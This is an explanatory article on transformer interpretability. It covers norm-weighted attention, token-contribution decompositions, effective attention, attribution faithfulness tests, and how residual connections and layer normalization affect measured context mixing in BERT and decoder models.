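# Value-weighted attention and token-contribution decompositions in transformers

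## What attention adds up, and what a contribution is

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) into a sequence of vectors and revises those vectors layer by layer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and today's large language models are based on it. The transformer's central operation, attention, lets the vector at one position take in information from other positions. For every pair of positions, it computes an attention weight between 0 and 1. These weights are easy to extract and draw, so researchers have often used them to infer which words a model relies on.

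An attention weight only scales a value vector, which can have any length and direction. The output of attention is the sum of these scaled vectors. Value-weighted attention and token-contribution decompositions measure the scaled vectors themselves. The simplest methods cover a single attention operation, while more ambitious ones track contributions through the rest of the network.

### Queries, keys and values

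The model first looks up a learned vector for each token (512 numbers long in the original base model) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. An attention head then multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value.

To update position i, the head scores every position j by taking the dot product of i's query with j's key and dividing it by the square root of the number of entries in the key. The division keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls. A softmax function then converts the scores into attention weights α_ij, which are positive and sum to 1 over j. The head multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results.

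A layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices. The base model of Vaswani and colleagues has eight heads, each with value vectors of 64 numbers. The layer joins the eight results into one vector of 512 numbers and multiplies it by a final learned matrix, the output matrix.

### Attention as a sum

That order of operations suits the hardware, but it hides a simple structure. Matrix multiplication is linear, so a head can apply its slice of the output matrix to each value first and take the weighted sum afterwards, with exactly the same result. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of one head at position i in this way:

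y_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j), with f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)W_O

Here x_j is the vector at position j, W_V and b_V are the head's value matrix and bias, and W_O is the head's slice of the output matrix. The vector f(x_j) is the transformed value vector of position j. Multiplying it by the attention weight α_ij gives α_ij f(x_j), the contribution vector of j to i.

The output of an attention layer is the sum of its heads' outputs, so position j contributes Σ_h α_ij^h f^h(x_j) to the layer's output, where h runs over the heads. If an implementation adds a bias after the output matrix, that bias is one extra vector that belongs to no token. McCormick (2025), who explains transformers for practitioners, finds it conceptually clearer to apply the attention weights after the output matrix, because that matrix belongs with the values. A head then has two largely independent parts. The queries and keys determine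 where it attends, and the value and output matrices determine how an attended token changes the result.

Take one head, three tokens, and vectors of only two numbers:

| Token | Attention weight | Transformed value vector | Contribution vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | (0.1, 0) | (0.07, 0) |
| 2 | 0.2 | (2, 1) | (0.4, 0.2) |
| 3 | 0.1 | (−1, 3) | (−0.1, 0.3) |
| Sum | 1.0 | | (0.37, 0.5) |

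Token 1 receives 70% of the attention but supplies only 0.07 of the first coordinate and nothing of the second. Token 3 supplies more than half of the second coordinate, despite receiving the least attention. It also lowers the first coordinate, which token 2 raises, so their contributions partly cancel. According to Cunningham and Cirone's *Contribution Weights* (2026), any such sum depends on the coefficients, the lengths of the vectors, and whether the vectors point the same way or against one another. An attention map shows only the coefficients, while the norm-based score of Kobayashi and colleagues, the length of α f(x), also accounts for the lengths.

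Given the weights and the vectors that a model has computed for an input, the contribution vectors sum exactly to the head's output. The approximations begin when someone reduces a contribution vector to a single number or follows it out of the attention operation into the rest of the layer.

### The rest of the layer

A transformer layer adds the attention output to the token's incoming vector through a residual connection, then does the same with the output of its next sublayer. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream, an idea that the Bau Lab, an academic interpretability group, credits in its course notes to a post by Anthropic. The residual connection affects how contributions are counted because a token now contributes to its own next vector both through its attention to itself and through the direct copy.

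Layer normalization rescales a vector by its own mean and standard deviation, then applies a learned scaling and shift. Vaswani and colleagues put it after the addition, giving LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)), and BERT, the language model that Kobayashi and colleagues analyse, keeps that order. Many later models normalize first and compute x + Sublayer(LayerNorm(x)). In Cunningham and Cirone's formula for recent language models such as LLaMA-3.1-8B, the transformed value vectors therefore come from normalized vectors. The sum has the same form in both designs, but only the first puts a normalization step between the contributions and the sublayer's output.

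The feed-forward layer comes after attention. In the original design, it multiplies each vector by a matrix that expands it from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets every negative entry to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix that brings it back to 512. It processes each position separately, so it moves no information between tokens. But it is not linear, so processing each token's contribution separately and adding the results generally doesn't give the layer's actual output. For example, if one token contributes +1 to an entry before the zeroing step and another contributes −1, the entry is 0 and stays 0, whereas zeroing the negatives in each contribution separately would give 1 and 0, which add up to 1.

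Transformers come in three arrangements: encoders, decoders and encoder-decoders. In an encoder, every position can attend to every other. In a decoder, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The implementation sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, so the sum for position i runs over j ≤ i. Systems that generate text from left to right, including most large language models, are decoders. An encoder-decoder model, the original translation design, uses an encoder to process the source sentence and a decoder to generate the translation. Each decoder layer has an additional attention sublayer that takes its queries from the decoder and its keys and values from the encoder's output. In that sublayer, the contribution vectors carry information from source words to positions in the translation.

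BERT is an encoder whose base version has 12 layers of 12 heads each. Its input consists of a special token [CLS], a stretch of text, a separator [SEP], a second stretch, and another [SEP]. In training, the special token [MASK] replaces some of the words, and the model learns to predict the original words. The position to study therefore depends on the task. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a small model to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, using a classifier attached to the final vector at the [CLS] position. To see how BERT resolves a pronoun, they masked the pronoun and looked at the attention weights from the masked position.

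After the first layer, the vector at position j already contains material from other positions, so a contribution vector in the ninth layer, for example, is tied to a position but only loosely to the word that entered there. Abnar and Zuidema's rollout method traces attention back to the input tokens. In each layer, it averages the attention weights over the heads, then averages the resulting matrix with the identity matrix, which represents the residual connection (A = 0.5 W_att + 0.5 I). Multiplying these matrices from the first layer upwards gives each position a set of weights over the input tokens. Rollout assumes that attention and the residual connection contribute equally and that the value vectors can be ignored, so *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats the product as a description of propagation through attention, distinct from the exact evolution of the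 model's internal vectors.

### Three questions behind one word

One way to measure how much a token contributed is to decompose the output into parts, one for each token, that must add up to the whole. In the example, token 1's part is (0.07, 0).

A token's contribution can also mean the output's sensitivity to it, that is, how far the output moves when the token's vector changes a little. Adding 0.01 to the first coordinate of token 1's transformed value vector moves the output by 0.007. The same change to token 2 moves it by 0.002, and to token 3 by 0.001. Token 1 now comes first, and the ranking matches that of the attention weights. Kobayashi and colleagues illustrate this with b = Σ ka, where the derivative of b with respect to a is k, whatever the size of a. A plain gradient therefore leaves out the vector's size, as an attention map does. They concede that the analogy is loose, because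 the real network is not linear.

Multiplying the gradient by the input accounts for the input's size, which the gradient alone leaves out. The product then captures both how large a feature is and how sensitive the prediction is to it (*Feature Attribution from First Principles*, 2025). The paper proves that for a linear model, every attribution method that satisfies its axioms, including that the parts sum to the whole, gives exactly this product. When the attention weights are fixed, attention is linear in the transformed value vectors, so gradient times input gives α f(x), the same vector as the decomposition. The two no longer agree when the weights can change, because changing x_j changes its key as well as its value, which shifts the attention that every token receives.

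Finally, the question can be how the output would change if we intervened to remove the token. If we delete token 1 from the example and keep the scores of the other two, the softmax redistributes the freed 0.7 in proportion to their weights. Those weights become 2/3 and 1/3, and the output changes from (0.37, 0.5) to about (1, 1.67). Although token 1 contributed almost nothing to the sum, deleting it changes the output more than any other single deletion because its large weight had kept the other two weights small. Value zeroing avoids this redistribution by setting the token's value vector to zero and keeping all the weights, so the head's output falls by exactly the token's contribution vector.

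The token that contributes least to the sum therefore has the largest effect when deleted, and neither result is wrong. A similar distinction applies to explanation methods more broadly. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) separates perturbation-based methods, which modify an element and record the change in output, from gradient-based methods, which measure sensitivity to small changes. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn against interpreting a decomposition of a prediction as the causal effect of an intervention, because that interpretation holds only under assumptions that authors rarely state.

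They also argue that every attribution method makes assumptions. One they stress is the reference point, which represents a feature's absence and can be a vector of zeros, an average over the data, or a sample from it. The decomposition of a single head is plain algebra, but it also has a reference point, the zero vector, because a token counts as contributing nothing when it adds nothing. Zero is a natural choice for a sum, but it is less obviously right for a network whose later layers have adapted during training to some typical vector in that place.

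### Testing a score by removing tokens

Any of these quantities can rank the tokens of an input, and the rankings often differ. To choose between them, researchers remove tokens and observe how the model's prediction changes. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) set out the usual form of this test, along with seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. It distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find agreeable, from faithful ones, which identify what the model relied on. Agreement with the human markings measures plausibility, but measuring faithfulness requires an experiment on the model.

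Suppose a classifier gives its predicted class a probability of 0.9, and a score singles out a handful of words as important. If deleting those words lowers the probability to 0.4, the comprehensiveness of the selection is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. A high value is good because it means the prediction depended on those words. If keeping only those words gives a probability of 0.85, the sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.85 = 0.05. Here a low value is good because it means the words alone nearly reproduce the original probability. The name can be confusing at first, since a smaller "sufficiency" means a more sufficient selection.

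Both numbers depend on how many tokens count as important. DeYoung and colleagues therefore repeat the deletion for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the falls in probability. They call this average AOPC, for "area over the perturbation curve", and compute an analogous average for sufficiency. The idea comes from image recognition, where *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) removed image regions starting with the most relevant. A better ordering produces a steeper drop and so a larger area above the curve. DeYoung and colleagues also score random orderings as a baseline, since some models lose confidence whichever tokens are deleted.

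Experiments differ in how they remove tokens. Abnar and Zuidema use "blank-out", replacing one token at a time with the symbol for an unknown word. Cunningham and Cirone leave the text unchanged and set the transformed value vectors of the chosen tokens to zero in every layer. For language modelling, they record the change in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, whereas DeYoung and colleagues record a class probability. A deletion that garbles the sentence may also disrupt the model's prediction for reasons unrelated to the missing word, so a fall in probability is imperfect evidence that the model was using that word.

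Evaluation criteria can disagree even when words are removed cleanly. Suppose a film review contains the word "superb" twice. Either occurrence alone may be enough for a positive verdict, so it scores well on sufficiency, but deleting just one changes little, so it scores poorly on comprehensiveness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that the two criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. They trace the conflict to the explanation itself, because a list of important words can mean either that the prediction depends on them or that they suffice to support it, and the list alone does not show which is meant.

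## Weighting attention by the length of the value vector

Many early studies of BERT used a token's attention weight to measure its contribution. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that this works only when the transformed value vectors all have about the same length. Their norm-based analysis multiplies each weight by the length of the vector it scales.

### From weight to length

In the sum y_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j), a longer contribution vector moves the output further. Because an attention weight is a positive number, that length is the product of two factors:

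‖α_ij f(x_j)‖ = α_ij ‖f(x_j)‖

The double bars stand for the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A token can have a very large attention weight and still add almost nothing to the output if its transformed value vector is close to zero.

The same reasoning applies to a whole head. A sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths (the triangle inequality), so a head's output can't be longer than the weighted sum of its value vectors' lengths. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a paper on language models that refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it from left to right, uses this bound to explain how a head can do almost nothing. The attention weights must sum to 1, so they can't all be zero, but if almost all the weight falls on tokens with very short value vectors, the head's update is close to zero.

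In the three-token example, the lengths reverse most of the ranking:

| Token | Attention weight | Length of f(x) | Length of contribution vector | Share of summed lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 8% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2.236 | 0.447 | 54% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 3.162 | 0.316 | 38% |

Token 2 has a higher norm-based score than token 1 because its vector is about 22 times as long, while token 1's weight is only 3.5 times as large. In general, the norm-based score reverses the order of two tokens only when the ratio of their vector lengths is larger than the opposite ratio of their weights.

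The percentages are convenient for comparing tokens, but they aren't fractions of the output vector's length. The three lengths add up to 0.833, while the output vector (0.37, 0.5) has a length of 0.622, because the contributions of tokens 2 and 3 partly cancel.

### Combining heads

A layer has several heads, and we can combine a token's contributions through them into one number in two ways. Suppose a token contributes (1, 0) through one head and (−0.8, 0) through another. Adding the vectors and then taking the length of the sum gives 0.2, while adding the two lengths gives 1.8.

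The length of the summed vector, ‖Σ_h α_ij^h f^h(x_j)‖, measures what the token adds to the layer's output, since the layer sums its heads. The sum of the lengths, Σ_h ‖α_ij^h f^h(x_j)‖, measures how much the token contributes through each head separately, including the parts that cancel when the heads are summed. Raw attention weights are never negative, so averaging them over heads can't reveal any cancellation.

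Kobayashi and colleagues combine attention heads in two ways. To match source words to translated words, they add the heads' vectors and then take the length of the sum. To chart BERT's layers by type of token, they take the length in each head and average over the 12 heads. The BERT charts therefore describe the average head, and a token that scores high in them could still add little to the layer as a whole.

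The earlier formulas for attention together with its residual connection covered only BERT-type models. Newer models have differently built layers and need a new derivation, which *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) gives for the Llama and Qwen families of decoders.

The idea also extends from tokens to whole heads. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) scores a head by the length of its output vector, averaged over all positions in the text. This score measures how active the head is rather than how much each token contributes, because the tokens' contributions have already been added together. The paper measures the length before applying the output matrix, which can stretch or shrink the vector. To measure a head's causal effect, it sets the head's output to zero in a separate experiment.

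### The bias inside every value

BERT's value transformation includes a bias, a learned vector that is the same for every token. Writing it out separately gives

f(x_j) = x_j W_V W_O + b_V W_O

Only the first term depends on the token. After weighting, token j's contribution vector includes α_ij b_V W_O, a share of the bias proportional to its attention weight. Since the weights sum to 1, these shares add up to b_V W_O, which the head adds regardless of the text or the attention pattern.

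Suppose the bias part in the three-token example is (0.1, 0). Token 1's transformed value vector is also (0.1, 0), so it is all bias, and its score of 0.07 depends on the token only through its attention weight. If we treat the bias as a separate term, token 1 contributes zero, token 2 contributes (0.38, 0.2) and token 3 contributes (−0.11, 0.3). These contributions and the bias still sum to (0.37, 0.5).

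Kobayashi and colleagues keep the value bias inside f(x) but drop the bias that BERT adds after the output matrix because, they argue, a fixed vector is irrelevant to the interaction between tokens. The same reason would justify removing the value bias. Removing it can raise or lower a token's score, since the bias may point against the token's own part of the vector. The choice doesn't arise in models without value biases, and Cunningham and Cirone's formula for decoders has no value bias.

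### What the lengths look like in BERT

The correction matters more when the lengths are more unequal. In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues measured the lengths in BERT-base (2018) on 992 Wikipedia sequences, each made up of two consecutive paragraphs with at most 128 tokens in total (122 on average).

They first calculated the coefficient of variation of ‖f(x)‖ in each head, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The average over all 144 heads was 0.22, so lengths typically ranged from 0.78 to 1.22 times the head's mean. A vector at the top of that range is about 1.6 times as long as one at the bottom. For most pairs of tokens, this difference changes their order only if their attention weights are already fairly close. But in the head with the greatest variation, the fourth in layer 2, lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

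The spread comes mostly from the value and output matrices. The lengths of the incoming vectors x had an average coefficient of variation of only 0.12, probably because layer normalization had just rescaled the vectors. A head's matrices stretch vectors more in some directions than in others. In the heads that the researchers sampled, the strongest stretch was at least 1.8 times the weakest. Two incoming vectors of the same length can therefore leave the head with different lengths if they point in different directions.

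Excluding special tokens, periods and commas, a token's attention weight had almost no correlation with its value vector's length. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.06. Separator tokens, however, had large weights and short vectors.

Rarer words tended to have longer vectors, while attention weight seemed unrelated to word frequency. The researchers rebuilt BERT's training data, which its developers had not released, and ranked the words in it from most to least frequent. They then averaged each token's attention weight and vector length over all heads and layers. Frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with vector length and only 0.06 with attention weight.

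Special tokens and punctuation account for part of that contrast. They are very frequent and attract a lot of attention, which hides a mild tendency for BERT to give more attention weight to rarer words among the rest. Without them, the correlation between rarity and attention weight rises to 0.28, while the correlation between rarity and vector length falls slightly but remains strong, at 0.69.

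Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that BERT takes less information from frequent words by giving them shorter value vectors. This fits the intuition that words like "the" help little in guessing a missing word. However, the evidence is a correlation averaged over the whole model. They didn't lengthen the vectors of frequent words to see whether predictions got worse, and frequency correlates with other properties, such as part of speech.

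Across BERT's vocabulary, frequent tokens tend to have small norms. Separators and punctuation also receive high attention weights, but frequent words as a group do not. Later work sometimes states the result too broadly. For example, *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025), which compares raw and length-weighted attention for detecting fabricated passages in generated text, states that frequent tokens often receive high attention weights but have small norms.

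### Measurements on decoder models

Value vectors also vary in length in decoders. Bricken and Pehlevan (2021), in *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, ran eight texts through the 117-million and 774-million-parameter versions of GPT-2, an early decoder, and found that some tokens that received little attention had very long value vectors. A weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 produces a vector of length 2, twice as long as a head would get by placing all its attention on a vector of length 1.

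They then tested whether a model needs value vectors of different lengths by training two GPT-2 models, one of which rescaled every value vector to length 1 before the weighted sum. The two models had virtually the same training performance, which suggests that unequal lengths tend to arise in training but aren't necessary. Rescaling the vectors could also make attention weights easier to interpret, although the output matrix can make the lengths unequal again.

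In 2026, Cunningham and Cirone reported a correlation of −0.287 between the logarithms of attention weight and relative length in LLaMA-3.1-8B, a more recent decoder. Relative length is the length of the transformed value vector divided by that of the layer's output. Large weights therefore tend to go with short vectors. The figure isn't directly comparable with the −0.06 for ordinary words in BERT, because it covers all positions, including the first token, which receives much of the attention in these models.

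They also tested whether the lengths help identify important tokens. They silenced tokens in order of importance in four decoders of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, and recorded the change in perplexity on grade-school mathematics problems. Length-weighted attention identified important tokens better than raw attention in all four, and a score that also uses direction did better still. They did not silence attention sinks, so the advantage doesn't come only from recognizing sinks.

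This extends support for the norm-based analysis's central claim, that vector length carries information the attention weights lack, well beyond BERT. Cunningham and Cirone did not compare vector lengths with word frequency, so their experiments do not test the frequency finding.

### Effective attention

Another way to correct attention weights is to remove the part that has no effect on the output. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) observe in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that different attention weights can produce the same output. The transformed value vectors of a head form a matrix T, with one row per token. In BERT-base, each head computes values with 64 dimensions, so at most 64 rows of T can be linearly independent. If the text has more than 64 tokens, the rows can be multiplied by coefficients, not all zero, so that they sum to zero. Adding these coefficients to the attention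 weights leaves the output unchanged.

Such combinations make up the left null space of T. For n tokens, its dimension is at least n − 64, so it grows with the length of the text. Brunner and colleagues split each row of attention weights into a component inside this space and one at right angles to it. They discard the first and call the second effective attention.

The three-token example has three vectors in two dimensions, so it also has a null space. Seventy times the first transformed value vector, minus three times the second, plus the third, is zero. Removing the weights' component along (70, −3, 1) changes them from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to about 0.009, 0.230 and 0.090. The output is still (0.37, 0.5), but token 1 has lost nearly all its weight. The new weights no longer sum to 1, and in other cases some can be negative.

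On this example, effective attention and the norm-based score agree that token 1 matters least but differ on the other two. Effective attention gives token 3 about 39% of token 2's score, while the norm-based score gives it 71%, because effective attention doesn't multiply by vector length and token 3's vector is longer. Kobayashi and colleagues make this objection when they say that Brunner's approach accounts only for whether a weight cancels.

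They also object that effective attention does not correct raw attention in short texts. Brunner and colleagues found that in BERT the two were identical for sequences of fewer than 64 tokens and diverged as sequences grew longer. A short sentence can easily contain a token with a large weight and a tiny vector, and effective attention would leave that weight unchanged. The norm-based score differs from raw attention at any sequence length.

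Researchers also disagree about which alternative weights should count. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) admits only weights that the head could produce from its queries and keys. In the three-token example, the entries of (70, −3, 1) sum to 68, so adding any nonzero multiple of this pattern to the attention weights would stop them from summing to 1. No other permissible weights give the same output, yet effective attention changes the original weights drastically.

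*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) therefore removes only patterns whose entries sum to zero, so the weights still sum to 1. The example has no such patterns, so this version would leave the weights at 70%, 20% and 10%. Brunner and colleagues had considered adding this constraint to their definition, but decided against it because the resulting weights could still contain a component that doesn't affect the output. They had also proved that the constraint doesn't generally make the weights unique. With more than 65 tokens in BERT, there are usually other sets of positive weights that sum to 1 and give the same output.

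### Gradients and the size of the input

Kobayashi and colleagues object that plain gradients leave out the size of the input. Elsewhere in their paper, Brunner and colleagues use the length of such a gradient to measure how much each input token contributes to a later vector.

Bricken and Pehlevan object that some gradient methods do take the length of the value vectors into account. Whether a method does so depends on what one differentiates by. If the weights stay fixed, the derivative of the head's output with respect to f(x_j) is the attention weight α_ij, which does not include the vector's length. The derivative with respect to α_ij is f(x_j), which includes the length but not the weight. Gradient times input includes both. The criticism therefore applies to plain gradients with respect to the token's vector, but not to all gradient methods.

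### Direction and the rest of the layer

The norm-based score discards the direction of the contribution vector. Two tokens that contribute (1, 0) and (−1, 0) would each score 1, even though their contributions cancel out. Cunningham and Cirone measured the cosine between transformed value vectors and the layer's output in LLaMA-3.1-8B. This cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions, and it averaged only about 0.012. Many value vectors were roughly perpendicular to the output or pointed against it, and length alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

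The Euclidean norm also treats all directions as equally important. The matrices in later layers may respond strongly to one direction and hardly at all to another, so a short contribution can matter more to the prediction than a long one.

Finally, the score covers only attention, not the residual connection or layer normalization. A contribution that makes up most of the attention output may still be small compared with the token's own incoming vector.

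## How residual connections and layer normalization change the measured mixing

BERT adds the output of attention to the token's incoming vector (the residual connection), then normalizes the sum (layer normalization). Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) extend the decomposition to all three steps in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*. They find that most of a token's new vector comes from its own position, even though nearly all of its attention goes to other positions.

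### Splitting layer normalization

The residual connection fits into the sum easily, because the vector it adds, x_i, belongs to token i.

Layer normalization looks harder, because it divides by a standard deviation and so isn't linear. Let y be the vector that enters it, m(y) the mean of y's entries, s(y) their standard deviation, and γ and β the learned scaling and shift. The symbol ⊙ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication:

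LN(y) = ((y − m(y)) / s(y)) ⊙ γ + β

If y is a sum of parts y_j, its mean is the sum of the parts' means. The numerator therefore splits, and the whole expression becomes

LN(Σ_j y_j) = Σ_j ((y_j − m(y_j)) / s(y)) ⊙ γ + β

Each term of the sum is one token's contribution. The shift β does not come from any token, and Kobayashi and colleagues leave it out of the analysis.

The split is exact, but the divisor s(y) is the standard deviation of the complete sum, so it depends on every token. The formula holds s(y) fixed at the value the model computed. Suppose a token's own part is (4, 4, −4, −4) and the other tokens' parts add up to (3, −3, 3, −3). The complete sum is (7, 1, −1, −7), which has mean 0 and standard deviation 5. If γ is all ones and β is zero, the token's own part becomes (0.8, 0.8, −0.8, −0.8) and the other tokens' combined part becomes (0.6, −0.6, 0.6, −0.6).

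Removing the context before normalizing lowers the standard deviation to 4 and makes the own part (1, 1, −1, −1). This changes the output by (−0.4, 0.8, −0.8, 0.4), whereas subtracting the context's part from the normalized output would change it by (−0.6, 0.6, −0.6, 0.6). The split accounts exactly for the output the model computed, but it doesn't predict what the model would compute without some of the tokens.

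Dividing by s(y) scales all the parts by the same factor, so it can't change their relative sizes. Subtracting the mean can change them, because it removes any part that adds the same amount to every entry, however large that part is. Scaling by γ can also change them, because it multiplies each entry by a different number.

### The mixing ratio

To compare the context with the token itself, Kobayashi and colleagues add up the parts of all other tokens and take the length of the result. They do the same for the token's own part, which includes the residual connection and the token's attention to itself. The mixing ratio is

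r_i = ‖context's part‖ / (‖context's part‖ + ‖own part‖)

In the example, the lengths are 1.2 and 1.6, so the ratio is 43%. The other tokens' vectors are added before the length is taken, so contributions that cancel one another don't raise the ratio.

They computed the ratio in 32 masked language models, the family of encoders to which BERT belongs. One of them was RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT whose developers dropped one of BERT's two training tasks, predicting whether one passage follows another. Using the Wikipedia sequences from their 2020 study, they compared five ways of measuring how much of a token's new vector comes from other tokens:

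| What the measurement includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Lengths of the contribution vectors | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, with rollout's equal split for the residual | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Lengths, with the actual residual | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Lengths, with the residual and layer normalization | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Rollout assigns half the weight to the residual connection regardless of the actual vectors, so its mixing figure is half the one for attention weights. The actual residual vectors are much longer than this assumption implies.

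These are averages over tokens and layers. In BERT-base, the ratio for a single token in a single layer ranged from 1.3% to 61.3%, but the average is stable. Across 25 copies of BERT-base trained from different random starting points, the average was 17.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. On film reviews, news and sentence pairs from ten domains, the average stayed between 18.3% and 18.6%.

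### Why attention adds so little

If the attention output were about as long as the incoming vector, the mixing ratio would be near 50%. Kobayashi and colleagues give several reasons why it is far lower.

One reason is that the value and output matrices shrink the vectors they process. Assuming that all heads share one attention pattern and that the incoming vector is random, the matrices multiply a vector's length by an estimated 0.88 on average in BERT-base and 0.80 in BERT-large. In the three smallest BERT models, they lengthen vectors by factors of 1.24 to 1.86, and those models also have higher mixing ratios.

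This can only be a small part of the explanation, because a factor of 0.88 would by itself lower the ratio from 50% to about 47%. RoBERTa-base doesn't fit the pattern, since its matrices lengthen vectors by a factor of 1.30 but its mixing ratio is lower than BERT-base's.

Another reason is that much of the attention weight goes to separators and other tokens with short value vectors, which add little to the output, as the same group found in 2020. Averaging also shortens the output, because a weighted average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than the vectors themselves. This happens even when the matrices lengthen each vector, so it may help explain the RoBERTa-base result.

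Layer normalization lowers the ratio further, from 22.3% to 18.8% in BERT-base. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute this to γ, which seems to scale down the entries where the attention output is large and so increase the residual's share. The drop is much smaller in RoBERTa-large, where the average goes from 19.8% to 19.7%.

### Which tokens take in more context

Early layers mix more than late ones. The Spearman correlation between a layer's depth and its average mixing ratio was −0.67 in BERT-base and −0.98 in RoBERTa-base.

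The [MASK] token is an exception. Its mixing ratio was 19–30% in BERT-base's middle and late layers, compared with 15–20% for all tokens together, and the other models and datasets showed the same tendency. This fits the training task, in which BERT mostly has to reproduce ordinary words, so preserving their incoming vectors works well, but has to infer a masked word from the surrounding text.

The mixing ratio also varies with word frequency. In BERT-base, its Spearman correlation with frequency rank was −0.54. The most frequent word has rank 1, so the vectors of common words take in more context and keep less of their own content. This agrees with the 2020 finding that BERT gives common words shorter value vectors. But the correlation varied with model size. It was −0.71 in BERT-large, close to zero in BERT-medium and positive in the three smaller models. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest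 that a model needs enough capacity to learn to discount common words.

### What a low ratio means

Kobayashi and colleagues use the low ratio to explain why performance hardly fell in several earlier studies that removed many attention heads or replaced their learned attention patterns with uniform ones. This result is less surprising if little of what attention adds remains after the residual connection and normalization. But a small contribution can still be important, so the ratio alone doesn't establish that attention matters little.

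In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023) object to the ratio because it counts everything that arrives through the residual connection as the token's own. After the first layer, the residual vector already contains context from earlier layers. In their view, the residual dominates the ratio and hides this context.

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) gives an example of how a word's measured contribution changes when vectors are traced back to the input. In one layer, the vectors at positions 2 and 3 add 10 and 4 points to the score of the next word, "time". Earlier layers have already mixed in the word "upon", which makes up half of the vector at position 2 and a quarter of the vector at position 3. "Upon" therefore contributes 5 + 1 = 6 points, which counting by position would assign to other words.

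We can check how much difference this makes with some arithmetic. If each layer of BERT-base takes 18.8% from the context, it keeps 81.2%. Assume, as rollout does, that shares multiply from layer to layer. After 12 layers, the part that has stayed at its own position throughout is 0.812¹², or about 8%. The same calculation for the other BERT models gives the following:

| Model | Layers | Average mixing ratio | Own share left after all layers |
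|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 2 | 37.3% | 39% |
| BERT-mini | 4 | 26.4% | 29% |
| BERT-small | 4 | 27.2% | 28% |
| BERT-medium | 8 | 18.7% | 19% |
| BERT-base | 12 | 18.8% | 8% |
| BERT-large | 24 | 14.9% | 2% |

BERT-large mixes least in each layer, but by the estimate in the last column it keeps the least of the original token. That estimate is rough, partly because it applies the average ratio to every layer and leaves out material that moves to another position and later returns. But it shows that a model can mix little in each layer and thoroughly overall. The per-layer figure still matters, because rollout's equal split would leave only about 0.03% of the original token in BERT-base.

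Brunner and colleagues used gradients to measure the cumulative share. They took the gradient of each token's vector with respect to every input token, then divided the length of the gradient for the token's own input by the sum of all the lengths. In BERT-base, the median share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last.

The final figure is close to 8%, but the earlier figures don't match what keeping 81.2% per layer would leave, which is 81% after one layer and 29% after six. Part of the gap comes from how the two methods count context. Brunner and colleagues measure the length of each other token's contribution separately and then add the lengths, so contributions that would cancel still count. Their gradients also pass through the feed-forward layers, which the mixing ratio leaves out. The agreement at the end is therefore weak support for the exact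 number, though both calculations suggest that context makes up most of the final vector.

Even when a token contributes only a small share of its own vector, that share can be enough to identify the token. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from last-layer vectors back to input vectors, then looked for the closest input vector in the same text. They recovered 93% of the tokens. In the last two layers, the original token was also the largest single contributor to its vector in 70% of cases, because the context's share is divided among many tokens.

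The objection by Mohebbi and colleagues thus applies to the claim that BERT's vectors contain little context, but not to the narrower claim that each attention block adds little. Kobayashi and colleagues themselves note that their low mixing ratios fit the token recovery results of Brunner and colleagues, which suggest that mixing happens gradually.

### GlobEnc and the second normalization

The mixing ratio also covers only the first half of the layer. After the attention block, BERT applies the feed-forward layer, adds its output to the running vector through a second residual connection, and normalizes again. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) tracks the contributions through to the end of the layer.

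Let z_j be token j's part of the vector that leaves the attention block, and let z⁺ be that vector plus the feed-forward output. GlobEnc assigns token j the part

((z_j − m(z_j)) / s(z⁺)) ⊙ γ₂

where γ₂ is the scaling in the second normalization. This uses the split derived above, but the result is no longer exact. The feed-forward layer isn't linear, so Modarressi and colleagues leave out its output, and the parts don't add up to the vector that leaves the layer. They point out that the feed-forward output still affects the scores through s(z⁺). However, that divisor is the same for every token's part at a given position, so it can't change which tokens rank highest there, nor the mixing ratio.

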